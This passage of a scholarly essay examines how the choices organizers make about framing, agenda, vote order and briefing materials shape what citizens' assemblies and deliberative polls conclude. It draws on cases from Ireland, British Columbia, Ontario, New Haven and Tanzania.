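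4. Therefore, on many issues there is no single considered judgment, and the organizers' choice among adequate conditions helps to make the judgment they report.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the word "many" in premise 2 is the weakest point. Goodin and Barisione describe ways conclusions could diverge, but neither shows how often they do. Barisione describes the research on the size of framing effects as very uncertain. He also cites evidence that people give more tolerant answers when an issue is framed as one of free speech and more authoritarian answers when it is framed as one of public order, but that the two frames seem to neutralize each other when presented together. He therefore recommends that organizers ask parties, unions, experts and civil society groups how each frames the issue, and then represent every major frame in the briefing and on the panels.

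If presenting the major opposing frames together cancels out their effects, carefully designed events should reach similar conclusions, and premise 2 would be false for most issues. But organizers would still have to decide which frames count as major, and opposing frames are unlikely to cancel out completely if one has a much more persuasive advocate.

Another reply to Premise 3 is that some divergence is simply error. If one briefing on pensions overstates the savings from a later retirement age by a factor of ten, its readers may support the change while readers of an accurate briefing oppose it. Like the man with the poisoned glass, the misinformed readers would change their minds if they knew the truth, so the difference between the groups is not evidence either way about whether a considered judgment exists. Premise 3 is much more plausible when both groups understand the savings and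 the hardship for manual workers, and differ only in how much weight they give each.

Defenders of A\* can overuse this reply. If they call a design inadequate only after it produces an inconvenient result, no pair of results could count against A\*. They have to say what makes a design adequate before they see what its participants conclude.

The answer may also differ from one issue to the next. Carlsmith allows that a person's possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal but all reject some options, such as devoting her resources to eating bricks. A public could be similar. In Dallas, every adequate design might leave the newborn bond well below the middle of the scale, while some designs put the $15 minimum wage above the middle and others put it below. The public would then have a considered judgment against the bond but no single one on the minimum wage.

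The best evidence for this view would come from experiments that randomly divide participants between two designs that people on both sides of the issue have accepted in advance. If the two halves regularly finished on different sides of the middle, premise 2 would look much stronger. The organizers could then give each half the other's briefing and more time for discussion. Both halves would have read the same material, though in a different order, so any remaining gap between their conclusions would be hard to attribute to missing information.

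Experiments would count against this view if they deliberately varied the framing, witnesses and speaking order, were large enough to detect a modest difference, and still found that groups reached similar conclusions. Differences between groups' conclusions would also count against it if they disappeared once the organizers corrected a factual error, or once members wrote down what they knew before hearing anyone else's answer.

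## The view that conditions need public authorization

Experiments could show whether careful designs lead to different conclusions, but not who has the authority to choose among them. On a third view of mini-publics, whether deliberation finds a judgment or helps to make one matters less than who set the conditions, what gave them the right to do so, and whether the people affected can contest the choice.

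Suppose a finance ministry wants to raise the retirement age. It hires a firm to run a citizens' assembly, approves the briefing and publishes only the final vote, which favors the increase. The briefing may have been excellent, and the members might have reached the same conclusion under any fair design. A roofer who has to work two more years can still complain that the ministry wanted this result, chose the evidence and gave him no way to question its choices.

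### Lafont's objection to deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, argues against proposals to let mini-publics make binding decisions. Some supporters of these proposals say that mini-publics decide well because their members have studied the issue. Lafont questions why the members should be a random sample of citizens if only the quality of the decision matters. Experts might do better, and so might a panel that left out people likely to be biased, as courts do when they select jurors. The supporters' argument also counts against elections, since it implies that people who have not studied the issues should not decide them.

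Other supporters say that citizens can trust the members because the members are like them. Lafont replies that on a contested issue this cannot be true of everyone. Suppose an assembly on assisted dying divides 60 to 40 after deliberating. If the sample is accurate, about 40% of the public would have ended up on the losing side if they had deliberated too. A citizen who did not attend cannot tell from the result which side she would have joined, because both sides read the same briefing and heard the same witnesses. She could find out by studying the arguments, but then she would be trusting her own judgment rather than the assembly's.

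Deliberation also makes the members less like the public, because they learn things that most people don't know. Lafont therefore calls it "usurpation" to present their conclusions as the voice of the people, especially when most people disagree with them.

Lafont applies this to a proposal by the philosopher Philip Pettit for a commission that would include ordinary citizens and oversee criminal sentencing. Pettit worries that after a horrific crime, politicians will win votes by demanding harsher sentences that do no good. Lafont answers that such manipulation would not bring back the death penalty in Europe, where most citizens have settled views against it. Informing a small commission leaves everyone else as easy to manipulate as before. This is a good point about lasting change, though persuading a whole population can take decades, and courts have to sentence people in the meantime.

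Lafont's objection applies even if no one has manipulated the members. She assumes balanced briefing and competent moderation, and she accepts that a good deliberative poll shows what the majority would think if it were informed. She denies only that this gives the result authority over people who have not been persuaded.

### Informing the public without binding it

Lafont describes three ways mini-publics can still be useful to citizens who are free to reject their conclusions. A minority can point to a mini-public that came to agree with it, and ask the majority to look at the arguments again. Citizens can put pressure on officials when a mini-public agrees with public opinion but the law conflicts with it. Lafont's example is background checks on gun sales in the United States, which 85% of the population supported but Congress did not pass. If an informed sample also supported them,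 politicians could not easily attribute the public's support to ignorance. Mini-publics can also draw attention to issues most people have no opinion on yet, such as gene editing or the terms of a trade agreement.

Some of Lafont's critics go further and argue that citizens may reasonably defer to a mini-public, as a patient defers to a doctor whose competence and aims she has reason to trust. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, many participants in a deliberative poll switched from favoring a directly elected president to favoring one elected by two-thirds of parliament. They reasoned that only the big parties could afford a national campaign, so a direct election would probably produce a party politician. A television viewer who disliked party politicians could learn of this change and the reason for it, and change her mind too.

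A citizen who deferred to a mini-public, as a patient defers to a doctor, would not be deferring blindly. But a patient can change doctors, whereas a citizen has to obey a mini-public with binding powers even if she distrusts it. The case for deference is therefore much stronger when the mini-public's conclusions are advisory.

Even advice can mislead. If millions of people revise their opinions because a sample of citizens did, a slanted briefing affects many more people than the few hundred who read it. The viewer in Australia therefore needed some assurance that the organizers had chosen the conditions fairly.

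### How organizers share control

One way to provide that assurance is to give opponents a say in the design. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Citizens Assembly* (2019), organizers generally set up an advisory board of independent experts and campaigners from both sides to vet the information members receive. Campaigners know the subject well and have a strong motive to notice when a briefing leaves out their best argument.

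Board members who represent opposing sides have less reason to notice what both sides leave out. On pensions, a board of employers and unions might argue for weeks about raising the retirement age without asking whether more immigration would make that unnecessary. Organizers also choose who sits on the board, and so decide which disagreements it represents.

Publishing the materials lets outsiders look for such gaps. The *Key Principles, Rules and Procedures* of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on gender equality promised live broadcasts of all plenary meetings and free access to all documents. Members can also have a direct say in whom they hear. The rules of an Irish Citizens' Assembly let them hear any representative group or individual they choose. This gives members real control, but those who are new to a subject may not know whom to ask for.

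### The Irish assemblies

Ireland has used mini-publics in national politics for over a decade, combining all these methods with a good deal of government control. *Gatekeepers or Guardians* (Saintraint, 2026) counts five citizens' assemblies since the Constitutional Convention, with recommendations on 18 topics in all. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *About Citizens' Assemblies*, the government proposes each assembly and the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, formally establishes it. The assembly then works independently within its terms of reference.

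The prime minister appoints a chair and a secretary to lead Ireland's Citizens' Assembly. According to the assembly, an Expert Advisory Group helps them write a balanced work program and recommends both the criteria for choosing expert witnesses and particular experts. The group also works with the chair and the secretariat to choose speakers from civil society and advocacy groups. A steering group of assembly members can recommend which outside groups to hear, but the chair issues the invitations. When the first assembly opened in 2016, The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that the assembly's steering group would also approve the expert panels.

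Several people therefore have a say in who testifies. Even so, Saintraint reports a worry that chairs shape the outcomes by selecting experts. The steering group's approval only partly addresses this worry, because members can reject a name on the list but may never learn of an economist or a doctor whom nobody proposed. Like Tucker, though, the critics have identified an opportunity for influence but have not shown an effect on the result.

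The government's influence starts earlier, with the decision whether to hold an assembly. Politicians sat alongside citizens in the Constitutional Convention, but not in the assemblies that followed. Saintraint traces this change to coalition negotiations, in which an independent member of parliament agreed to support a minority government if it put abortion on the agenda. No one outside the government has a reliable way to start an assembly, and the government in office when Saintraint wrote had chosen not to convene one.

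An OECD guideline recommends that a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority run the process. Irish civil servants told Saintraint and a colleague that the country already trusts them to run its core public institutions, so their running assemblies should not be controversial. That answers doubts about their competence, but the OECD's concern is that a prime minister who wants a particular result also appoints the people in charge. Requiring opposition parties to approve the chair would address that concern more directly.

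Written rules let people check what the organizers did. In early 2018 the secretariat discovered that the recruitment of seven new members had not followed the procedure for random selection, which caused a public controversy. A biased choice of witnesses is harder to detect, because no procedure specifies what an unbiased list would look like.

### What commissioning governments choose

Governments that commission mini-publics also differ in the designs they favor. In *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?*, Ramis-Moyano, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 226 mini-publics that public authorities in Europe commissioned between 1979 and 2021. They classified each by the ideology of the largest governing party at the level of government that commissioned it. They also separated formats that ask citizens for detailed recommendations from shorter ones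 that mainly collect opinions.

| Largest governing party | Mini-publics | Detailed recommendations | Three days or longer | Over 200 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 95 | 80% | 72% | 1% |
| Christian Democrats | 69 | 45% | 46% | 19% |
| Liberals | 37 | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| Conservatives | 15 | 87% | 87% | 0% |
| New Left and Greens | 10 | 70% | 80% | 20% |

The contrast is clearest between Social Democrats and Christian Democrats. Conservatives do not fit a simple left-right division, but they commissioned only 15 of the events, many of them in Britain, where longer formats are usual.

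Some of the apparent effect of Christian Democratic ideology could be an Austrian preference for citizens' councils, a format that typically brings together about 15 people for less than two days. Austria held 28 of Europe's 32 citizens' councils, and Christian Democrats commissioned most Austrian mini-publics.

The study compares designs, not conclusions, so it does not show that parties get the answers they want. But a government that chooses a short event also limits the members' control over it. People who meet for a day and a half have little time to find a gap in the briefing, let alone call a witness who could fill it.

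### Whether the public notices the conditions

The public can authorize or contest the conditions of a deliberation only if people care what those conditions were. Two survey experiments suggest that most people care only a little.

Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, asked people in Finland about a real citizens' jury of 33 people that advised the environment ministry on climate policy in 2021. They varied four parts of the description:

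- whether the ministry alone had organized the jury, or university researchers had organized it for the ministry
- whether the text added that the members represented the population as well as possible by age, gender, education and place of living
- whether it mentioned that the members had studied balanced information and questioned seven experts
- whether it included an excerpt from the jury's statement

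This gave 16 versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), and about 175 people read each one. The 2,992 participants also included a group that read nothing about the jury. Respondents rated the jury on six questions, and the researchers combined the ratings into a trust score from 0 to 10.

Information about the organizer, the selection of members and the quality of their information had no detectable effect on the score. Reading the excerpt raised the score from about 5.2 to 5.6. Himmelroos and colleagues describe this as a very large effect that accounts for over half of the variance in trust, but their figures imply that all four pieces of information together account for about 1%.

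The excerpt may also have raised trust because people liked what it proposed. The jury had criticized some of the ministry's plans, but the researchers chose a passage that supported cheaper climate-friendly food and opposed artificial price rises. None of the versions described a bad procedure, either. People who are indifferent to hearing that a jury questioned seven experts might still object if they heard that all seven worked for the same company.

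Some respondents in the Luxembourg experiment did learn unwelcome facts about an assembly's members. In 2022, during a national climate assembly, researchers randomly assigned 2,250 survey respondents to seven groups. A control group read only a general introduction, and the other six also read one true fact each about the members. One group read, for example, that 40% of members had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population. Another read that 80% of members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population. A third read that Luxembourg nationals made up 53% of both the members and the population. All respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one.

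None of the six facts made a significant difference across the whole sample. The control group averaged 6.2, and people who learned about the matching share of nationals averaged 6.3. The researchers then split respondents by whether they had said, months earlier, that they would accept such an assembly's recommendations. Among those who had not said so, learning about the matching share raised the average from 5.9 to 6.4. Those who had said so became less willing to accept the recommendations when they learned that the assembly had too few people with little education, too many government supporters or too many people who put the environment before jobs.

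These differences make sense, but they are less certain than the overall result. Four of the twelve comparisons were significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, and only one of the six facts described fair representation.

Public trust therefore looks like a weak check on organizers. If people respond more to the recommendations than to the procedure, a badly designed assembly that proposes something popular could earn more trust than a careful one that proposes something unpopular, such as a tax. Contesting the conditions would fall mostly to opposition parties, journalists and campaigners, who have the time and motive to do it.

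### Authorization and forecasting

Suppose that every party in parliament approves a briefing on pensions after an open consultation, and nobody notices a serious error in it. The organizers have full public authorization, but their assembly's conclusion is still a poor guide to what people would think if they knew the truth. A university team without authorization might run a better event and predict informed opinion accurately.

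Authorization helps to settle which conditions d the organizers should use in J(P, X, d). It does not make the result equal to the result under other conditions, or to the public's average full-consideration attitude. Seeking authorization can improve accuracy, since opponents who examine a briefing will probably catch some of its errors, but their approval is only evidence that the briefing is sound.

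Authorization is most useful when several adequate designs would lead to different conclusions and neither the facts nor people's values favor one design. Electoral systems raise the same problem, because the same votes can give one party a majority under first-past-the-post and force it into a coalition under proportional representation. Citizens can accept either result without believing that the distribution of seats reflects what voters really wanted, because they accept how their country adopted the rule and know that they can change it. An assembly could likewise report what its members concluded under conditions that parliament had approved, without claiming that the whole public would agree.

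Organizers who want more than government approval can aim for a defensible design, meaning conditions that informed people on different sides of the issue could accept as fair. This standard is practical because it requires only that people could accept the conditions, so organizers do not have to consult everyone. But it also lets organizers claim an acceptance that no one has given. Their case is stronger when actual opponents have agreed to the design before seeing the results.

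### Choosing the conditions for choosing conditions

A mini-public asked to choose the conditions, perhaps because that seems more democratic, would need a question, a briefing and witnesses of its own. Someone would have to set the conditions d′ for the body that chooses d, then the conditions d″ for the body that chooses d′, and so on. The choice of d′ could easily affect the choice of d. For example, a panel will probably invite economists if its briefing describes pensions as a budget problem, but may invite doctors and care workers if the briefing describes them as a problem of old age. If experts or an AI system chose the conditions instead, someone would still have to instruct them, and the same question would arise about who sets those instructions.

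In practice, the regress has to stop somewhere, and in Ireland it stops at parliament, which voters can replace even though no mini-public designed it. That is a reasonable basis for legitimacy, but it gives the parties in power a large say over bodies that may criticize them. Alternatively, the members of a mini-public can revise the conditions as they go, by asking for new witnesses or a different agenda, though their first briefing will still influence which revisions they think of.

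Organizers could also test whether the regress matters in a particular case by giving two panels different briefings, asking each to design an assembly on pensions, and running both assemblies with randomly selected members. If the assemblies reached the same conclusion, the choice between the two briefings would have made little difference. If they reached opposite conclusions, a third panel would face the same problem, and parliament would have to choose a design and take responsibility for the choice.

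## Evidence on the question and the agenda

Organizers choose a mini-public's question and agenda before the members meet. Their choices can limit the conclusion by fixing a goal that members have to accept, leaving out options members might have preferred, or setting the order in which members compare the rest.

When an agenda leaves out an option, the conclusion doesn't show whether participants would have chosen it. In *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums* (2008), the sociologist Amy Lang gives the example of residents who help to set a public budget but have to close a deficit by cutting spending, because they aren't allowed to consider raising taxes. If they close a library to save a swimming pool, we learn that they would rather lose the library than the pool, but not whether they would have paid more tax to keep both.

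### Goals that members could not change

Two national climate assemblies that finished in 2020 worked toward targets they had not chosen. Six House of Commons committees asked the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament had made that target law in 2019, so the members discussed how to meet it, not whether 2050 was the right date. Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that had campaigned for a citizens' assembly, wanted net zero by 2025, which would have required far more drastic measures.

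The French prime minister asked the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for Climate for measures to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice." The government had good reason to include fairness, because it had recently abandoned a rise in fuel taxes after the yellow vest protests. The British question did not mention fairness, but members still put fairness within the UK near the top when they ranked the principles that should guide climate policy. A consideration can therefore enter the discussion even when the question omits it.

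Members can also interpret their remit broadly. The French members proposed making "ecocide" a crime and adding environmental protection to the constitution, although neither measure would directly cut emissions by a known amount. They voted down a 28-hour working week that some members had suggested. Neither assembly replaced its target.

When an assembly is given a fixed target, its conclusions depend on that target. For example, most members might support a tax on frequent flyers as the fairest way to reach net zero by 2050, even if they would have preferred a later date and no tax had that been an option. Neither country ran a second assembly with the target left open, so nobody knows how much the target changed the recommendations.

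### When the order of votes decides

The order of comparison can matter even when every option is on the table and nobody changes their mind. Suppose an assembly of 120 people has to choose among three pension plans, and its members form three equal blocs:

- 40 members rank the plans A, B, C
- 40 members rank them B, C, A
- 40 members rank them C, A, B

In a vote between A and B, A wins by 80 to 40. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. Each time, only the people who like the losing plan best vote for it. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, identified in the 18th century.

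If the assembly votes on two plans at a time and drops the loser, the result depends on where it starts:

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

A chair who knows the rankings and wants plan B to win only has to hold it back until the second vote. The chair can also determine the winner by leaving a plan out. A wins without C, B wins without A, and C wins without B.

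Members may foresee this and vote strategically. If the assembly starts with A against B, the members who like A best will end up with C, their last choice. If they voted for B in the first round instead, B would beat A by 80 to 40 and then beat C, giving them their second choice. But even if everybody votes with this much foresight, each of the three possible opening votes still leads to a different winner, so strategic voting doesn't remove the chair's power.

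The order of votes has this effect only when there is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others one to one. If members vote honestly, a Condorcet winner wins every vote it is in, whatever order the chair chooses. How much the example should worry organizers therefore depends on how often real groups lack one. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that cycles and related problems make democracy less meaningful, but several later researchers have found that cycles are rare.

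### Agreement on what the choice is about

Deliberation might make voting cycles less likely. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) argue in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that it does so even when it does not bring people closer to agreement on the best option, as long as they see the options as lying along the same line.

Their example is electricity. Participants may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. (This was true of wind when the polls they studied were held.) If people judge the options by weighing cost against cleanliness, the options fall naturally on a line from coal to gas to wind. A person's preferences are single-peaked on that line if she has a favorite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. If everyone's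 preferences are single-peaked, someone whose favorite is coal ranks gas second and wind third, and nobody ranks gas last.

Suppose that, of 120 people, 45 like coal best, 30 like gas best and 45 like wind best, and that all their preferences are single-peaked on a line from coal to gas to wind. Gas beats coal by 75 to 45, because everyone who likes wind best would rather have gas than coal, and it beats wind by the same margin. Gas has the fewest first choices, but it wins in any order of votes because it is the favorite of the person in the middle of the line. It wins even though people disagree as much as before about which option is best.

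No such line exists for the three pension plans, because whichever plan goes in the middle, 40 of the 120 members rank it last. At most 80 members, or two-thirds, can have single-peaked preferences on the same line. List and colleagues use the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line as their measure. If nobody ranks two options equally, this share can't fall below two-thirds with three options, one-third with four, or two-fifteenths with five. A cycle becomes less likely as the share rises.

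They calculated the share before and after deliberation for 13 issues in nine deliberative polls. Six of the polls were about electricity in Texas, and the others were about the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and local taxes around New Haven, Connecticut. On average the share rose by 0.10. The rise depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

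| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change | Change among better-informed participants | Change among less-informed participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The last two columns divide participants by how much they knew at the end. They leave out three of the low-attention issues because those polls asked too few factual questions.

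The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The four options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so participants could easily see how to arrange them on a line. Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, which is good evidence that people were not just converging on the same answer.

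Learning probably played a part, since the share rose more among the better informed on every issue where List and colleagues could make the comparison. They take this as a sign that participants did more than copy the rankings of politicians they liked. But the better informed may have differed in other ways.

The study is weaker evidence about cycles themselves. The polls measured a condition that makes cycles less likely, but a Condorcet winner existed on all 13 issues before and after deliberation, so there were no cycles for deliberation to remove. The existence of these winners is still reassuring about the order of votes, because honest votes between pairs of options would have produced the same winner in any order. The results are less encouraging for well-known controversies, where the share did not rise overall. List and colleagues reply that many important issues receive little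 attention, and that deliberation should help when such an issue becomes prominent.

The briefing materials can shape the shared line along which participants arrange the options. If every participant reads a booklet that presents electricity as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, most will probably arrange the options that way, and gas will look like the compromise. A booklet about how much fuel the region has to buy from elsewhere might put a different option in the middle. Organizers who can no longer choose a winner by setting the order of votes may therefore gain some influence over the result through how they describe the choice. This is another form of Barisione's worry about framing.

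The line itself changed in the Australian poll, where many participants switched from supporting a directly elected president to supporting one appointed by parliament. Before deliberation, the order that fitted most people's rankings put direct election between an appointed president and the Queen, and direct election was the Condorcet winner. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle and was the Condorcet winner. Neither change occurred among 227 people whom the researchers had interviewed at the start but who did not attend. The appointed president would have won after deliberation whichever option was in the middle, because it was the first choice of 209 of the 327 people who named one.

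### The agenda in British Columbia

The agenda of a citizens' assembly involves many more steps than rating a list of options. *But is it For Real?* (Lang 2007) examines these steps in British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform. Lang attended all but one of the weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of the members afterwards.

The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly had a mandate to study how electoral systems turn votes into seats and to decide whether to recommend replacing the province's first-past-the-post system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its only seat. Any new system the members recommended would go to a binding referendum. They were free to keep the old one, so the mandate left the main question open, but it excluded other complaints about politics. According to the assembly's report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the provincial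 legislature had approved these terms unanimously.

Two political scientists, Ken Carty and Campbell Sharman, wrote the course and gave most of the lectures over six weekends. They covered five families of electoral systems and introduced criteria from a report by the Law Commission of Canada, which they presented as questions for the members to answer. The members questioned these criteria. The lecturers had described stable government as the great strength of first-past-the-post, but in the small groups people objected that a stable majority could ignore voters until the next election.

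After 50 public hearings, the members returned in September to choose. The staff asked each small group to name its three most important values and its least important one. The full assembly then adopted local representation, proportionality (seats in line with votes) and voter choice as its criteria. Every group had put strong majority government last. Lang found that the exercise set the terms of all the later arguments, although some members thought it a waste of time. One member told her that the excessive power of parties had been a close fourth for many people. If the staff had asked for four values, this issue might have made the official list, although it influenced the members anyway.

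Only two systems seemed to meet all three criteria. Under the single transferable vote, or STV, voters in districts with several seats rank the candidates, and any votes a candidate does not need go to those voters' next choices. A mixed-member proportional system keeps single-member districts and adds members from party lists to bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote.

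The staff suggested designing the single transferable vote (STV) system first, because it needed about five decisions and the mixed system needed 15 or 16. The members finished STV in one weekend and went home pleased. The next weekend, they got stuck on the mixed system and managed only an outline. This order may not have given both systems the same chance to look workable. But the mixed system really was more complicated, and the members would have found that out whichever system they designed first.

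On the decisive weekend, the members preferred STV to the mixed system by 123 votes to 31. The next day they preferred it to first-past-the-post by 142 to 11. These two votes rule out the problem in the pension example. STV beat both rivals one to one, so it was the Condorcet winner among the three and would have won in any order of votes if members' preferences had stayed the same. FairVote, an American group that campaigns for electoral reform, reports that the members then voted 146 to 7 to send their proposal to a referendum.

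If the agenda influenced the choice, it did so before the votes, by shaping the systems and the members' opinions of them. The most likely influence was a ruling on the size of the legislature. The written mandate did not specify whether members could recommend more than the existing 79 seats, and after some argument the staff told them to stay at 79. Several members later told Lang they thought this limit had probably biased the process toward STV.

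The ruling made the mixed system worse at providing local representation, which members from remote areas cared a great deal about. FairVote describes the mixed option as having 60% of its seats in local districts and 40% in the proportional part. With 79 seats in total, that leaves about 47 for local districts, so the average district would have to grow by two-thirds. The province's two largest districts already covered over 160,000 square kilometers each. Keeping all 79 local seats with the same 60/40 split would have required a legislature of about 132.

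But STV would have enlarged the districts too. The assembly planned two or three seats for each district in the north, which meant combining existing districts. Its members accepted this because each region would keep the same number of representatives and voters could choose among candidates of the same party. Many also disliked party lists for reasons unrelated to the number of seats. Reversing the result would also have required 47 of the 123 members who voted for STV to change sides.

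Lang concludes that the staff controlled the procedure while the members developed their own reasons for the choice. The result partly supports her. The members did not choose a mixed system, although several expert panels in Canada had recommended one and a union and Green Party campaigners promoted one at the hearings, so they were not just following the most common advice. The interviews are better evidence of the members' reasons than of the effect of the 79-seat rule, because people cannot reliably report what they would have chosen under a different rule.

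Although every party in the legislature had approved the mandate and an all-party committee had approved the senior staff, the staff set one of the most consequential conditions by interpreting a gap in the text.

### Three assemblies and three electoral systems

Ontario and the Netherlands soon held assemblies of their own, and Lang notes that the Dutch one followed the British Columbia model closely. As Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues (2011), in *When Citizens Decide*, describe them, all three asked randomly selected citizens to design an electoral system, and the members spent most of a year learning, consulting the public and debating. One of the book's authors is Carty, who had taught the course in British Columbia. The three assemblies recommended different systems:

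| | British Columbia, 2004 | Ontario, 2006–07 | Netherlands, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | First-past-the-post | First-past-the-post | Proportional, with party lists |
| Recommendation | Single transferable vote | Mixed-member proportional | Keep party lists, but let people vote for either a list or a candidate |
| What followed | 57.3% support in a referendum that required 60% | About 37% support in a referendum | The government did not adopt it |

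The format does not lead everyone to the same system, and a long course on the alternatives did not always turn members against the system they had. The Dutch kept the main features of theirs. Their constitution requires proportional representation, and their voters had not seen the kind of lopsided results that had annoyed people in British Columbia, where one party won 77 of 79 seats in 2001 with 58% of the vote.

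The two Canadian provinces make a closer comparison. Both used first-past-the-post, and both assemblies ended up comparing STV with a mixed system. British Columbia's assembly chose STV, while Ontario's chose the mixed system and voted 94 to 8 to recommend it. Ontario's plan also enlarged the legislature from 107 seats to 129, of which 39 would go to party lists. Ontario's members could soften the loss of local seats by adding seats, an option that staff in British Columbia had ruled out.

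This is what one would expect if the 79-seat rule had pushed members in British Columbia toward STV, but it is weak evidence that the rule did so. In the notation J(P, X, d), P, X and d all differed between the two assemblies. The provinces had different populations, geography, parties and recent elections, and the assemblies had different teachers. Party lists may have worried people less in Ontario. The Ontario assembly also began after British Columbia's referendum and could learn from it, so the two were not independent trials. With only one assembly in each province, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

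## Evidence on briefing materials and expert witnesses

Researchers can make a better-controlled comparison than the one between British Columbia and Ontario by randomly assigning participants in a single project to groups that receive different information, or the same information at different times. Teams in Connecticut, Tanzania and Finland have done this.

Experiments can help show when people change their minds. If they mostly do so while reading at home, a slanted booklet is the main danger, but if they do so while questioning witnesses, the choice of witnesses deserves more scrutiny. These stages are hard to separate in a deliberative poll because participants discuss what they have read and then work together to write questions for the experts.

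### Two issues in New Haven

In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend discussing whether the regional airport should expand, maintain or end its passenger service, and whether the towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, turned this deliberative poll into an experiment. The organizers sent everyone briefing materials on both issues. On Saturday morning, a random half of the 16 small groups discussed the airport and questioned experts about it, while the other half did the same for revenue-sharing. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire, and the two halves swapped issues for the afternoon. On Sunday, they all returned to both issues.

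When they filled in Saturday's questionnaire, both halves had received the same invitation and booklet. The only difference between them on revenue-sharing was that one half had just spent a session on it. Participants rated each option, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The revenue-sharing score was the average rating of the two non-compulsory options (a voluntary agreement between towns, or state incentives to share) minus the rating of full local control. The airport score was the rating of expanding the service minus the rating of ending it. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

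| Score and half of the sample | First interview | After first session | End of weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-sharing, half that discussed it first (68 people) | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Revenue-sharing, half that discussed the airport first (64 people) | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Airport, half that discussed it first (64 people) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport, half that discussed revenue-sharing first (68 people) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

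The half that began with revenue-sharing moved 0.31 toward it in the first session, while the other half hardly moved. The other half then moved 0.32 after its own session on revenue-sharing. A quirk of one half would be unlikely to recur in the other, so this is good evidence that the sessions caused the change. The two halves also finished with almost the same score on revenue-sharing.

The ordering of people's preferences followed the same pattern. In the half that discussed revenue-sharing first, the share of people whose rankings fit a single line rose from 0.47 to 0.78 after one session. In the other half, it rose only from 0.56 to 0.63, then to 0.84 after those participants had discussed the issue too. The Condorcet winner in each half also switched from state incentives to a voluntary agreement during the period when that half discussed the issue.

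The half that had discussed the airport moved 0.17 toward ending the service and the other half moved 0.08, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the half that discussed the airport first, the share of rankings that fitted a single line barely changed during that session, from 0.80 to 0.81. Farrar and colleagues think discussion had little effect because people had already heard a lot about the subject. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue-sharing seven times. The published article, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), also reports that across seven deliberative polls, the more participants knew beforehand, the less their average opinions changed, with a correlation of −0.61.

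This explanation is plausible, but the New Haven results alone give it only modest support. The difference between the halves on the airport has a standard error of about 0.10, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.27. The effect on revenue-sharing was about 0.24 larger than the effect on the airport, but that is only about twice the standard error of the comparison. The results also varied within the revenue-sharing issue. On a second score, which compared non-compulsory with compulsory sharing, the half that had discussed revenue-sharing moved 0.09 after the first session and the other half moved 0.04. That difference could also be due to chance.

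The experiment is less informative about the booklet. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary from a research center that promotes randomized trials, concludes that most of the change in views on revenue-sharing came from the deliberations, not from the invitation, the briefing or casual conversation. That is fair as a conclusion about the effect of receiving a booklet, but many participants may have barely read theirs. By the end of the first session, the half that discussed the airport first had improved only from 27% to 34% on the two factual questions about revenue-sharing, while the half that discussed revenue-sharing had improved from 24% to 64%. People who studied the booklet closely might have changed their minds at home.

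The booklet could also have influenced people through the discussion, because moderators tried to have groups consider all the arguments in it. If it had contained different arguments, both halves might have moved less, or in another direction. Both halves received the same booklet, so comparing them can't test this. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the experts from that of the small-group discussion, because each session included both. Farrar and colleagues leave open how much each contributed.

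### A video or a weekend in Tanzania

A national experiment in Tanzania separated information more clearly from the rest of the event. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022), in *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse*, asked what ordinary people wanted to do with the country's newly discovered natural gas. They interviewed 2,001 adults in 200 localities. In 100 randomly chosen localities, 702 people watched a roughly 30-minute video on the arguments for and against various policies. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties had contributed to the script and approved it.

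The researchers then invited 401 randomly chosen viewers to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam in April 2015. The 370 who came discussed the issues in groups of about 15 and questioned panels of experts. Some weeks later, interviewers reached 93% of the original sample by phone. The working paper, *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (2020), reports the effects in standard deviations, compared with people in localities where nobody saw the video.

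| Outcome | Video only | Video and invitation to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas over using it for cheap energy | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
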